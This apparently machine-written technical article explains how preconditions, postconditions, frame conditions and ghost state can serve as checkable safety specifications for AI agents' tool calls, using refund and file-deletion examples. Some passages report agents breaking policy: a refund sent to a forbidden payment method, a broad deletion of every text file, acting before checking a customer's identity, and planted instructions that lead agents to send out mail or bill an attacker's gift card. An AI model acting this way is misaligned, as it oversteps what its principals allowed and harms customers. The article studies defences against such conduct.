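# Preconditions and postconditions as safety specifications for the actions of AI agents

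## Preconditions, postconditions and AI agents: the basic ideas

A precondition is a logical condition that must hold when a program calls a function, and a postcondition is one that must hold when the function returns. Together they form the function's contract. Computer scientists developed the idea from the late 1960s onwards to prove programs correct. It has gained a new use with AI agents, which are systems in which a language model acts on the world by calling functions, such as those that send emails or pay refunds. A requirement such as "never refund more than the customer paid" is easy to write as a condition on the refund function, and a machine can then check the condition whichever model made the call.

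### The Hoare triple

The usual notation goes back to 1969, when Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, set out axioms and rules for proving properties of programs, building on earlier work by Robert Floyd. In its modern form a Hoare triple looks like this:

    {P} C {Q}

The triple means that if the precondition P is true before a piece of program C starts, then the postcondition Q is true when C finishes. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models write postconditions, gives the example of a function that finds the largest number in a list. Its precondition is that the list is not empty. Its postcondition is that the returned value occurs in the list and that no element of the list is greater. Both conditions are needed, because a function that always returned some enormous number would usually meet the second, and one that returned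 any element of the list would meet the first. The postcondition does not specify how the function should search.

Hoare's triple describes a program's result only "provided that the program successfully terminates". One of his examples is a program that divides x by y. It sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0, then repeatedly subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q as long as y is no greater than r. Hoare proved, without any precondition, that x = r + y × q and r is less than y when the program finishes. If y is 0, the loop subtracts nothing and runs forever, but the theorem remains true because it concerns only runs that end. Computer scientists call this partial correctness: whenever the program starts in a state satisfying P and terminates, Q holds. A refund function that always hangs is therefore partially correct, even if the customer never receives the refund. Total correctness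 also requires the program to terminate from every state satisfying P.

### Contracts and blame

Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, turned these conditions into a method for everyday programming and built them into a language, Eiffel. He modelled the method on commercial contracts, such as one between a client in Paris and a courier. The client provides a package of at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pays 100 francs; the courier delivers it within four hours. If the package is too heavy, the courier owes the client nothing. Likewise, a function may do anything if its precondition is false when it is called. A false precondition therefore indicates a bug in the calling code, while a false postcondition indicates a bug in the function if the precondition was met.

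Take a tool, refund(order, amount), that pays money back to a customer. The shop's records hold, for each order, the sum that the customer paid and the sum that the shop has refunded so far. A first contract for the tool has one condition on each side:

    refund(order, amount)
      precondition:   0 < amount ≤ order.paid − order.refunded
      postcondition:  order.refunded = old(order.refunded) + amount

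The expression old(...), which comes from Eiffel, stands for a value as it was when the call began. Suppose a customer paid 100 dollars and has already been refunded 30. The precondition allows any amount up to 70. If a program calls refund with 80, the bug is in that program. If it calls refund with 70 and the recorded total refunded is then anything other than 100, the bug is in refund. The contract is incomplete because it has no frame condition, which is the part of a postcondition that rules out changes to anything else, such as another customer's order.

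Real payment services have a similar rule. According to *Create a refund*, in the documentation of the large payments company Stripe, a charge can be refunded in several parts until all of it has been returned, and any attempt to refund more than is left produces an error. The function itself tests the amount, which in Meyer's terms makes this a different and more tolerant contract, in which the caller may ask for any amount and an error is one of the specified outcomes. Meyer wanted programmers to put each condition either in the precondition or in a test inside the function, never in both, because duplicate checks make software more complicated and so less reliable. A caller can also guarantee a precondition without testing it if the postcondition of the previous call already implies it.

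Leaving out these checks assumes that the caller's programmer has read the contract and can fix the bug. According to a tutorial by Eiffel Software, contracts govern the relation between two software modules, and input from a human or an external device needs ordinary tests instead. A language model that picks the arguments of a call is more like the human than the module, because no programmer wrote the call and a sentence in a stranger's email may have influenced it. For agents, it makes sense to keep Meyer's division of fault but still test the precondition.

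### Agents, tool calls and the three cases

An AI agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools, which are functions with a name, a description and a schema (a list of the arguments and their types). Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for the company's Claude models, explains that the model never runs anything on its own. It emits a structured request, known as a tool call, which might contain the name "refund", an order number and an amount. Other code runs the function and returns the result to the model, which may then make another tool call. Because request and execution are separate steps, a check can run between them. The schema can require the amount to be a number, but a precondition is needed to ensure that it doesn't exceed what remains refundable, because that depends on the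 shop's records at that moment.

What there is to verify depends on what the AI system writes, and there are three cases.

In the simplest case, the AI writes the body of a function, such as the code inside refund, for which a contract already exists. A proof must show that the body meets the postcondition on every input the precondition allows. This proof is done once, before the code goes into service. *TrustedCode* (2026) tests a pipeline of this kind, in which a language model adds types to AI-generated Python code and translates it into the language of Why3, a verification tool. If the proof fails, the model receives the error log and tries again, up to ten times. The proof covers the translation, so it applies to the Python only if the translation is faithful.

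An agent may instead write a plan, which is a program that calls existing tools. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a current example, in which Claude writes a Python script with loops and branches. One script can check the expenses of 20 employees, which would ordinarily take 20 exchanges with the model. The tools already have contracts, so a checker needs to verify how the plan combines them. On every branch, each call's precondition must follow from what the plan has established by that point. The check takes place after the model has finished the plan and before any tool runs, a sequence that Meijer (2025), in *Guardians of the Agents*, summarizes as "generate, verify, then execute". For example, if a plan refunds 40 dollars twice on an order with 70 dollars left, a checker can find the error before any refund is issued, because the postcondition of the first refund leaves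 only 30 dollars and the precondition of the second is therefore false.

Most often, though, the agent picks one call at a time and reads each result before choosing the next. The later calls haven't been written yet, so nobody can examine them in advance. A checker can only verify each call with its actual arguments just before it runs, and then the tool's result. *ToolGate* (2026) attaches a triple {P} t {Q} to each tool t for this purpose. P is a condition on a recorded state, and Q is a condition on that state and the tool's result.

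Agents do make calls whose preconditions are false. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) examined 4,398 recorded runs of a coding agent and found 9,595 such calls among 120,801, about 8%. Typically the agent named a file that did not exist or imported something that a module did not contain. Most of the runs in the sample failed, which raises the overall figure a little, but the rate in successful runs was still about 6%. By Meyer's rule, each of these calls is a bug in the caller. When the agent recovered from a failed command, it needed a median of three further steps, but a refund tool that paid out on a false precondition would do more harm than that delay.

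### Proof before the run and checks during it

Static verification means proving, before the code runs, that it meets its contract on every input allowed. A runtime check tests a condition on the actual values while the program or agent runs. The difference shows in a small bug. Suppose an AI system writes this body for refund, leaving out the lines that move the money:

    if amount == order.paid - order.refunded:
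        order.refunded = amount
    else:
        order.refunded = order.refunded + amount

Whoever wrote the first branch was thinking of a full refund. A developer tests the code on a new order of 100 dollars, once with a refund of 30 and once with a refund of 100. Both tests pass, and together they exercise both branches. Now suppose the customer asks for the remaining 70 dollars on the order where the shop has already refunded 30. The precondition holds, the first branch runs, and the record shows 70 dollars refunded where the contract requires 100. The customer has all the money back, but the shop's records still allow a refund of 30. If the customer claims it, the same branch sets the record to 30 and makes 70 dollars refundable again, and this can repeat indefinitely.

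Random testing could easily miss this bug. For a 100-dollar order counted in whole cents, there are 50,005,000 combinations of an earlier refunded sum and a permitted amount, and only 9,999 of them, about one in 5,000, trigger it. An experienced tester might well think of the case, but a proof does not depend on that, because it treats the earlier sum and the amount as unknowns. In the first branch the postcondition becomes amount = old(order.refunded) + amount, which is true only if the earlier sum was zero. The precondition does not guarantee this, so the proof fails, and the remaining equation points to the missing case. If the developer corrects the line, the proof succeeds for orders of every size.

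Hoare described the usual alternative in 1969, in which programmers try a program on a reasonably wide variety of cases and then believe it will always work. Meijer makes the same point about evaluations of AI models, which can reveal harmful behaviour but cannot guarantee its absence.

A runtime check would also catch the faulty refund, but only after the money had gone, when it compared 70 with the required 100 and raised an alarm. Checking the precondition happens before the refund, but it would not have helped here because the precondition was true. A precondition can also stop being true between the check and the action, as Meyer noted for programs that run in parallel. For example, two agents may each find 70 dollars refundable on the same order, and each then refund 70. The advantage of a runtime check is that it needs no mathematical description of the function's body and can handle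 values that nobody could know in advance. It therefore suits an agent that picks one call at a time, where it can be carried out by a monitor, a piece of software between the agent and its tools. Proofs and runtime checks can use the same conditions. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* points out that the same postcondition can be used in a symbolic proof and to judge the results of automated tests.

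### Safety and liveness

A contract covers a single call, but many requirements on an agent apply to its whole run. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the standard classification of such requirements. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the run ends, and a property as a set of runs.

A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. Formally, every run that violates the property has a finite beginning that no continuation can make satisfy it. "The agent never pays back more than the customer paid" is a safety property, because the record up to the excessive payment is enough to show the violation. A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens. Formally, every finite sequence of states has at least one continuation that satisfies the property. "Every approved refund eventually reaches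 the customer" is a liveness property, because however long the customer has waited, the money may still come. With a five-day deadline, this requirement becomes a safety property, because a refund that hasn't arrived by the end of the fifth day violates it whatever happens later.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, total correctness combines partial correctness, a safety property that forbids finishing in a state that violates the postcondition, with termination, a liveness property.

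"Safety" has a technical meaning here that differs from the everyday one. An agent that does nothing satisfies the safety property of never refunding too much. An agent that watches a patient and never raises the alarm violates a liveness property, though most people would call it unsafe.

### What can be proved when the model cannot

None of these techniques shows that the language model itself is safe. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) report in *BEAVER* that researchers generally consider it infeasible to verify large language models with firm guarantees because of the models' size. For a given prompt and a mechanical test of the answer, their method computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that the model's answer passes. They applied it to five models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each pair of bounds covers only one prompt, and for a larger population of prompts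 the method gives a statistical estimate from a sample. An agent's prompts include emails and web pages that no one could list beforehand.

Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* that if the C in {P} C {Q} is a call to a language model, the postcondition is guaranteed only where the surrounding program checks the reply. They studied 496 places in 40 popular open-source agent systems where a program calls a model and acts on the answer. The program made some check before and after the call at 82% of these places, but met the full required contract at only 5.3%. Language-model agents that had not seen the code wrote the required contracts, and human reviewers checked them, so the 5.3% depends partly on how demanding the contracts were.

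The other approach is to leave the model unverified and prove properties of its outputs. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) require an agent to submit, with every tool call, a proof that the call respects the agreed constraints. A small program checks the proof and lets the call run only if the proof is correct. They say that this is not "a verification of the model". The guarantee covers a hostile agent as well as a careful one, because its assumptions concern only the proof checker, the software that confines the agent and the descriptions of what the tools do.

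A function body, a plan and a single call are all finite pieces of text that a machine can check against written conditions, whatever produced them. The open question is how much such a check can establish about an agent's code and calls, and how much must be assumed.

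## Writing a safety requirement as conditions on a function

Companies usually write an agent's rules as prose, in a policy document that the model receives along with its instructions. The first step is to split the document into single requirements and set aside sentences that do not constrain the agent's actions. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) did this for the policies of three agent benchmarks in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. They set aside "User's profile contains their email", for example, because it only gives information, and a ban on storing personal data permanently, because the agent has no control over storage. The next step is to assign each requirement to a tool. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model separates the tools that change something from those that only read, then writes a checklist for each tool in the first group. Read-only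 tools can need conditions too, since showing one customer's order to another breaches privacy.

### From a policy sentence to a contract

Suppose the shop's policy includes the rule "A refund may not exceed what the customer paid, less any earlier refunds, and it goes back to the original payment method." The first contract for refund(order, amount) covered only the recorded sum, so a function could satisfy it by raising that sum without sending any money.

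Whoever writes the full contract must therefore first choose the state, the set of facts that the conditions can mention. For this sentence, the state must include a table of orders, with each order's customer, payment method, sum paid and sum refunded, and a list of the payments that the shop has sent out. If the table did not record the payment method, nobody could express the second half of the sentence as a condition.

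Next come the effects. A refund raises the refunded sum by the amount, and it adds one payment of that amount, to the original method, to the list. The precondition has to ensure that the policy permits these effects, so the order must exist and the amount must be positive and no more than what is left. The frame condition then covers everything else in the chosen state:

    refund(order, amount)
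      precondition:
        order ∈ keys(orders)
        0 < amount ≤ orders[order].paid − orders[order].refunded
      postcondition (effects):
        orders[order].refunded = old(orders[order].refunded) + amount
        payments = old(payments) + [(order, orders[order].method, amount)]
      postcondition (frame condition):
        orders[order].paid     = old(orders[order].paid)
        orders[order].method   = old(orders[order].method)
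        orders[order].customer = old(orders[order].customer)
        keys(orders) = old(keys(orders))
        for every o ≠ order in keys(orders):  orders[o] = old(orders[o])

Here keys(orders) is the set of order numbers in the table. The last line expresses "no other order changes". The list of payments needs no line in the frame condition because the new list equals the old one plus a single entry, which rules out a second payment.

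Without the frame condition, the contract would allow serious faults. In the earlier example, the customer paid 100 dollars for an order and the shop has refunded 30. A faulty body that refunds the other 70 might correctly set the refunded sum to 100 but also raise the sum paid to 170. Both required effects would hold, yet 70 dollars would still be refundable, and the customer could claim them repeatedly. The line about orders[order].paid rules this out. The last line rules out a body that handles this order correctly but resets the refunded sum on somebody else's order.

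With the frame condition, we can show that the policy's limit holds for a run of any length. Suppose that before a call no order has more refunded than paid. The precondition guarantees that the old refunded sum plus the refund amount is at most the sum paid. The first effect makes that total the new refunded sum, and the frame condition keeps the sum paid unchanged. So the limit still holds for this order, and it holds for the others because they haven't changed. The limit is therefore an invariant, provided that it held at the start and every other tool with access to the table preserves it.

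No real tool could satisfy this contract on every call, because a bank can decline a payment or be unreachable. The usual remedy is to allow a second outcome, so that the tool returns either "done", with the effects above, or "failed", with the orders and payments unchanged. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks an agent's plans, uses a postcondition of this kind for cancelling flights, under which the reservation ends up either cancelled or unchanged. Allowing failure also keeps the precondition short. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, pointed out that nobody can list everything an action needs to succeed. Rowing across a river, for example, requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, among endless other conditions. When the contract allows failure, the precondition has to list only what makes a refund permissible. The drawback is that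 a refund tool that always returns "failed" satisfies the contract.

How well a precondition enforces a policy depends partly on the tool's arguments. In τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, a shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes this as a precondition on the tool for returns: the payment method in the call must match the one on record for the order, or its identifier must contain the text "gift_card". In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had the policy in its instructions but still tried to make that refund, a call that the precondition rules out. The gift-card condition is looser than the policy because it accepts any identifier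 containing the right text. Something else, such as the tool's own code, has to ensure that the card exists and belongs to the customer. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the risk with an example in which a planted instruction leads an agent to bill a price difference to an attacker's gift card. The shop's refund(order, amount) avoids the problem because the agent cannot choose a payment method.

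### The delete_file example and the frame problem

Meijer has an example in which the missing frame condition does the damage. An agent has a tool, delete_file, that takes a pattern, so that "*.txt" stands for every file whose name ends in .txt. A user asks it to delete foo.txt and bar.txt. The model writes a plan, delete_files, with the single call delete_file("*.txt"), because one call is shorter than two. The obvious contracts are these:

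    delete_file(pattern)
      postcondition: every file that matches pattern is absent

    delete_files()
      postcondition: foo.txt and bar.txt are absent

Both file names match the pattern, so the plan deletes both files and meets its postcondition. A verifier therefore accepts the plan, even though it also deletes every other text file. Meijer faults the postcondition rather than the model, because the postcondition is too weak to exclude a result that the user did not want.

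To fix this, he adds a frame condition to the tool: a file that does not match the pattern is present after the call if and only if it was present before. He concludes that the "*.txt" plan then fails to verify. Strictly, this conclusion also requires a frame condition on the plan: every file other than foo.txt and bar.txt is present afterwards if and only if it was present before. Suppose the folder also contains notes.txt. After the call with "*.txt", the tool's postcondition implies that notes.txt is absent, but the plan's frame condition requires it to be present, so the proof fails. If only the tool has a frame condition, the plan's contract does not require notes.txt to remain.

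The tool's frame condition is needed for another reason, which is to let correct plans pass. Consider a plan that deletes foo.txt in one call and bar.txt in the next. A verifier that knows the tool only by its contract must allow for anything that the contract does not exclude. Without a frame condition, the second call might bring foo.txt back, and the verifier has to reject the plan. There are four combinations:

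| Frame condition on | One call with "*.txt" | Two calls, one per file |
|---|---|---|
| neither | accepted | rejected |
| the tool only | accepted | accepted |
| the plan only | rejected | rejected |
| both | rejected | accepted |

With no frame condition anywhere, the verifier accepts the destructive plan and rejects the careful one.

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this difficulty the frame problem in 1969. They were trying to prove that if one person looks up another's number in the telephone book and dials it, the two will then be in conversation. The proof failed because nothing stated that the caller still had a telephone after looking up the number, or that the other person was still at home. McCarthy and Hayes could add such statements one by one, but with m facts and n actions they might need m × n of them. A company with 50 tools and 200 database fields could need up to 10,000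 statements.

Software engineers ran into the same problem. In *"And nothing else changes"*, Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter trace the length and clumsiness of many specifications to the fact that preconditions and postconditions offer no way to say that a procedure "changes nothing else". Verification languages now have a shorthand for this. In Dafny, for example, a "modifies" clause lists what a function may change, and the verifier treats everything else as unchanged. For refund, the clause would name the order's refunded sum and the list of payments.

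### How planning programs describe actions

AI planning researchers had adopted a similar convention much earlier. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) presented a program for planning a robot's movements. The program describes each action by a name, a precondition and its effects, given as a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete. The precondition for pushing an object from x to y is that the robot and the object are both at x. When the robot goes from a to b, the program deletes "the robot is at a" and adds "the robot is at b". It keeps every fact that the action's description does not name. An earlier problem solver needed an explicit rule that objects stay where they are when the robot moves, and might have to prove after each move that a given box had not shifted.

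PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which researchers introduced in 1998 for a competition between planning programs, kept the convention. An action that deletes one file looks like this in PDDL:

    (:action delete-file
      :parameters (?f)
      :precondition (present ?f)
      :effect (not (present ?f)))

The frame condition is implicit. The effect removes one fact, so by convention every other file stays. But this convention covers only the actions, not the goal. If a planner also has an action that deletes all text files, and the goal is that foo.txt and bar.txt be absent, the planner may well choose that action because it reaches the goal in one step, as in the second row of the table above. Whoever writes the goal still has to specify which files must survive.

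The convention also needs care with facts that depend on other facts. If a box moves, "box 1 is next to box 2" may become false, although no one listed that change among the effects. Nilsson and Fikes handled this by storing each derived fact with the basic facts it depends on. A contract can have the opposite problem. If the shop also stored a running total of the day's refunds, a frame condition that allows no other changes would be too strong, because every correct refund must raise the total. It is safer to leave the total out of the state and define it as a sum over the list of payments.

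Logicians took longer to accept the idea behind the convention, that a fact persists unless there is reason to think it has changed. Raymond Reiter proposed a formal version in 1980. Lifschitz writes in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that it remained suspect for years, until work on logic programming and satisfiability solvers vindicated it. It is still an assumption about the description, not the world. Nilsson and Fikes warned readers to distinguish the action in the plan from the routine that moves the robot. If the shop has the code of its refund tool, it can try to prove the frame condition, but it has to take the condition on trust for a tool that another company runs.

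### Ghost state: order, budgets and the origin of data

The refund contract still permits a refund to anyone who asks for one. Suppose the policy adds that the agent must check the customer's identity before any refund. This is a rule about the trace, and it cannot be expressed using the table of orders. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, constructed four short traces in which each call is legitimate on its own but the trace breaks a rule. In one, the agent issues a refund before the required policy check. In another, it makes a third transfer where the rule allows two. A check that examines each call with no memory of earlier calls misses all four violations.

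The solution is to add ghost state, which consists of bookkeeping variables that exist only for the conditions and the proof. The refund function never reads them, so it would behave identically without them. To verify a plan, He and colleagues use a step counter, logs of calls and a map of where each value came from. A shop needs much the same variables for rules about budgets, data flow and the order of actions.

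For order, the ghost variable is a log to which every call adds an entry:

    verify_identity(customer)
      postcondition: log = old(log) + [(verify_identity, customer, result)]

    refund(order, amount)
      additional precondition:
        (verify_identity, orders[order].customer, true) ∈ log

The log entry for the identity check must name the customer who owns the order. Otherwise, an agent could check one customer and refund another. Kamath and colleagues similarly let an agent view an order only if an earlier lookup by email succeeded and returned the user who owns the order. In one of their test cases, a customer asked to return a camera, and the agent looked up and disclosed the order's details without checking who was asking. A second language model was supposed to enforce the policy but failed to. The log also needs frame conditions requiring every tool to add its own entry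 and nothing else, because otherwise a proof would have to allow for a tool that forged an identity check.

Policy sentences about order often don't specify how long a check remains valid. Sankar and colleagues provide three expressions for the past. "Once" means that a matching event occurred earlier, "previous" means that the condition held at the last relevant event, and "since" means that a condition has held without interruption since some event. The identity rule above uses "once", so a single check covers all later refunds to that customer. A stricter shop could require that the customer confirmed the refund and that the order has not changed since. Rules also need a precise scope. The sentence "authenticate the user before any action", taken literally, blocks the tools that authenticate the user. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a rule-writing system whose raw output had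 this problem.

A budget needs only a number. If the shop allows an agent to refund 500 dollars a day, the ghost variable is the sum spent so far:

    refund(order, amount)
      additional precondition:   spent + amount ≤ 500
      additional postcondition:  spent = old(spent) + amount

The agent can then refund 70 dollars on each of seven orders, for a total of 490 dollars, but not on an eighth, even though the eighth order taken alone would allow it. The same inequality gives the largest amount still permitted. In an example from Sankar and colleagues, an account has spent 60 of its budget of 100, and their software can replace a request to spend 70 with one to spend 40 if the task allows a smaller amount.

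For data flow, each value carries a record of its origin. Meijer uses the rule that nothing from the user's mailbox may go into an email to an address outside the company. As conditions on two tools, the rule becomes:

    fetch_mail()
      postcondition: origin(result) = {mail}

    send_email(to, body)
      precondition: to is a company address, or mail ∉ origin(body)

A value computed from other values has all of their origins, and a constant has none. Suppose someone has hidden an instruction in the description of the mail tool, and the model therefore writes a plan that fetches the mail, summarizes it and sends the summary to an outside address. The summary comes from the mail, so its origin contains "mail" and the precondition of send_email is false. The verifier rejects the plan before the agent has read any messages, without having to recognize the attack.

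This works well for a plan, in which each value has a visible source. It works less well when the agent picks one call at a time, because the model then writes the body of the email after reading the mail. If everything the model has read counts as an origin, the precondition is too strong and blocks every later email to an outside address, even harmless ones. Xiao and colleagues instead compare text, treating an address or other target as untrusted if it appears in a tool's output but not in the user's message. Their check is too weak because it doesn't track information that the model has reworded.

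In principle, contracts can express any safety property of a run of tool calls if they can refer to a complete log of the run. Each call's precondition can require that adding the call to the log would not violate the property in a way that later calls cannot repair. Some violations become visible only in a tool's result, so a postcondition can detect them but not prevent them.

### Which requirements fit into contracts

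Not every requirement is a safety property of tool calls. The table sorts requirements by what they need.

| What the requirement needs | Example | How far preconditions and postconditions reach |
|---|---|---|
| A condition on one call | No refund exceeds what is left on the order | All the way |
| A condition on the trace | An identity check comes before any refund | All the way, with ghost state |
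| A liveness condition | A confirmation eventually follows every refund | Only with a deadline or at the end of the run |
| A comparison between runs | Outsiders learn nothing about the mail | Only if the conditions describe two runs at once |
| A probability | Fewer than one refund in 1,000 goes to the wrong person | To a stricter rule or a count, not to the probability |
| A judgement with no agreed formal definition | Be polite; do nothing harmful | Only to a substitute that someone has defined |

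Many of the requirements companies write down belong in the first two rows. Hong and colleagues found that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements in their three benchmarks. Of these, 88 needed only simple checks, such as comparing an argument with a database entry, and 5 needed software that tracks the order of calls or the flow of data. The sample is small, and a language model wrote the policy that contributed 57 of the 126 requirements.

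Rules about order may be rare in policies, but agents break them often. Hong and colleagues found none that needed order tracking in τ²-bench, the successor of τ-bench. On the same benchmark, Sankar and colleagues stopped 1,702 calls, of which 411 were out of order, mostly because the agent acted before authenticating the customer or reading the record. Of those 411 calls, 164 were stopped only by one of two rules that are stricter than the benchmark's policy. The two counts are compatible, partly because the line between the first two rows depends on what the state includes. If the shop's database has a field for "identity checked", the identity rule is a condition on one call. Otherwise, the rule needs a log.

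Liveness requirements are harder to express this way, because a precondition can block a call but cannot cause one. If a confirmation must eventually follow every refund, Xiao and colleagues check the rule when the session ends. This amounts to a postcondition on the whole run that every refund in the log has a later confirmation. A stricter rule requires the confirmation to be the agent's next action after a refund. That rule is a safety property, so a monitor can reject any other action. Neither rule can make the agent act, though the system Xiao and colleagues built does send it a reminder.

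Strict information flow compares runs. The requirement is that two runs which differ only in the content of the mail send exactly the same messages to outsiders. Tracking the origin of values does not guarantee this. Consider a plan with this line:

    if "merger" in mails: send_email(outsider, "See you on Monday")

The body is a constant that doesn't come from the mail, so the precondition of send_email holds. Yet an outsider who knows the plan can tell whether the mail mentions a merger by whether the message arrives. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that such implicit flows make strict enforcement challenging. A contract can express the requirement if it covers two copies of the plan at once. The precondition is that the copies start with the same data except for the mail, and the postcondition is that they send the same messages outside. A verifier that has the whole plan can try to prove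 that it satisfies this contract. A monitor that watches an agent choose one call at a time has only one run, so it can't make the comparison.

A probability is likewise a property of many runs, not of a single one. The rate of refunds to the wrong person could be below one in 1,000 even if one such refund has occurred, or above it despite a clean record. A contract can impose something stricter, such as an identity check on every refund, or it can use a counter to stop all refunds after the second complaint in a day. The counter limits the damage but doesn't establish the rate. Xiao and colleagues mention two systems that work with probabilities directly. Agent Behavioral Contracts treats satisfying a contract as a matter of probability, and ProbGuard uses a learned model of the agent to estimate the risk ahead and intervenes when it exceeds a threshold. The accuracy of ProbGuard's estimate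 depends on the accuracy of that model.

The remaining requirements depend on judgement. In a review of 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents, Hong and colleagues found that 49 stated no requirements and another 19 stated only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Even rules that look precise can depend on judgement. The airline policy in τ²-bench forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and somebody has to decide what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest replacing this rule with one that a program can check, which blocks the compensation tools until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". This condition is precise but too strong, because it also blocks compensation for a customer who writes "I want something for my trouble".

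Politeness and many kinds of harm depend on what the agent writes to the user, which conditions on its tool calls don't check. Of the planted-instruction attacks that Xiao and colleagues' contracts missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. A developer can treat the reply itself as a tool call, with the precondition that a second language model rates the text as polite. A monitor can enforce this precondition on every reply, but that guarantees only that the second model rated the text as polite, and the rating may be wrong.

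## How a program is proved to meet its conditions

A contract covers every input that its precondition allows, which is usually far too many to run. A static verifier therefore calculates a logical formula from the code and the contract and tries to prove it, without running the code. If the formula is true, the code meets the contract. *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (Dijkstra, 1975) introduced the calculation on which most verifiers build.

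### Weakest preconditions

The calculation works backwards through the code, from a condition Q that should hold at the end to what must hold at the start. The weakest precondition of a piece of code S for the goal Q, written wp(S, Q), is true in exactly those states from which S is certain to finish with Q true. To prove the triple {P} S {Q}, including termination, it is enough to prove the single formula "P implies wp(S, Q)" instead of examining every run of S.

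Three rules cover assignments, sequences and branches. Here := sets a variable to a value, and ⇒ means "implies":

    wp(x := E, Q)              =  Q with E in place of x
    wp(S; T, Q)                =  wp(S, wp(T, Q))
    wp(if B then S else T, Q)  =  (B ⇒ wp(S, Q)) and (not B ⇒ wp(T, Q))

Take the central line of a refund function, which adds the amount to the sum refunded so far. The goal is that this sum never exceeds the total that the customer paid. After the line runs, "refunded" has the value that "refunded + amount" had before, so the rule puts that expression into the goal:

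    line:                                refunded := refunded + amount
    goal after the line:                 refunded ≤ total
    weakest precondition:                refunded + amount ≤ total
    with total = 120 and refunded = 30:  amount ≤ 90

The condition amount ≤ 50 would also guarantee the goal, but it is too strong because it excludes a legitimate refund of 80. The condition amount ≤ 100 is too weak because a refund of 100 would bring the sum to 130. The calculation gives the upper limit in the shop's contract for refund, so nobody has to guess it, but it does not give the lower limit, 0 < amount. A "refund" of −1,000 dollars would reduce the recorded sum and still meet this goal, so the ban on negative amounts must come from another requirement.

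The rule for a sequence of statements starts with the last one. If the code adds a and then b to the refunded sum, and refunded ≤ total must hold at the end, then refunded + b ≤ total must hold before the second statement and refunded + a + b ≤ total before the first.

A branch gives one condition for each way through it. Suppose the function tests the amount itself, as Stripe's does:

    if refunded + amount ≤ total then refunded := refunded + amount
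    else do nothing

The first branch requires that refunded + amount ≤ total implies refunded + amount ≤ total, which is always true. The second requires only that refunded ≤ total before the function runs. The function is therefore safe for any amount, provided that the shop's recorded refunds did not already exceed the total.

Loops are harder, because the code may go round any number of times. Dijkstra's exact definition says that for some number k, the loop reaches the goal within k rounds. As k has no upper limit, this is rarely a formula that a machine can simplify. Verifiers instead ask for a loop invariant, a condition J that holds before every round. Leino (2009), in *Specification and Verification of Object-Oriented Software*, derives what a verifier must then prove about a loop "while B do S" with the goal Q:

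    entry:         J holds when the loop starts
    preservation:  for all values of the variables that S changes,
                   J and B  ⇒  wp(S, J)
    exit:          for all values of those variables,
                   J and not B  ⇒  Q

By induction, J then holds after every round, and Q holds whenever the loop ends. To prove that the loop ends, Dijkstra added a variant, a whole number that decreases with every round and cannot go below zero. Because an invariant replaces the exact definition, the proof of a correct loop fails if the invariant is poorly chosen. Dijkstra regarded most of the work on branches as routine but thought a loop needs "the invention" of an invariant and a variant.

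### The call rule

The remaining rule, for calls, matters most for agents, because their code consists largely of calls to tools. In *Formalization of a Realistic Verification-Condition Generator for an Intermediate Verification Language*, Gladshtein and Leino (2026) describe one part of the rule for the calling code and one for the called function. In the calling code, the verifier must prove that the precondition holds for the actual arguments, and it then continues from an arbitrary state that satisfies the postcondition. For the called function, the verifier starts from an arbitrary state that satisfies the precondition, follows the body, and must prove the postcondition at the end.

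For refund, the calling half comes to this:

    wp(refund(order, amount), Q)  =
        0 < amount ≤ total − refunded
        and, for every number r:
            r = refunded + amount  ⇒  Q with r in place of refunded

The number r stands for whatever the refunded sum may be after the call. The frame condition determines which variables need such a replacement. It keeps the total fixed, so the verifier can still use anything it had established about the total before the call.

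Verus' *Preconditions (requires clauses)*, a tutorial page for a verifier of Rust programs, shows how a contract is used to check a caller. Its example function, octuple, multiplies an 8-bit number by eight. The result must also fit in 8 bits, which hold only −128 to 127, so the precondition limits the argument to between −16 and 15. Verus rejects the call octuple(20) because 20 is out of range, and accepts octuple(10). But if the caller then asserts that the result is 80, the proof fails even though the assertion is true, because the contract has no postcondition yet and Verus does not use the function's body to check the caller. The proof succeeds once the programmer adds the postcondition that the result is eight times the argument.

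According to the introductory guide to Dafny, when the verifier checks a caller, it ignores the called function's body and relies only on its contract. Suppose the only postcondition of an absolute-value function is that the result isn't negative. A function that always returns 0 also meets that contract, so the verifier can't prove to the caller's benefit that the absolute value of 3 is 3. Because proofs about callers depend only on the contract, a programmer can rewrite a function's body without disturbing them, as long as the new body meets the old contract.

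Gladshtein and Leino proved that this method, known as modular verification, is sound even for functions that call each other recursively. It looks circular because the proof of each function assumes that the others meet their contracts. But until the first moment in a run when some condition fails, every assumption has been true, so the proof for the function running at that moment applies and rules out the failure. This argument establishes only partial correctness, so termination needs a separate proof.

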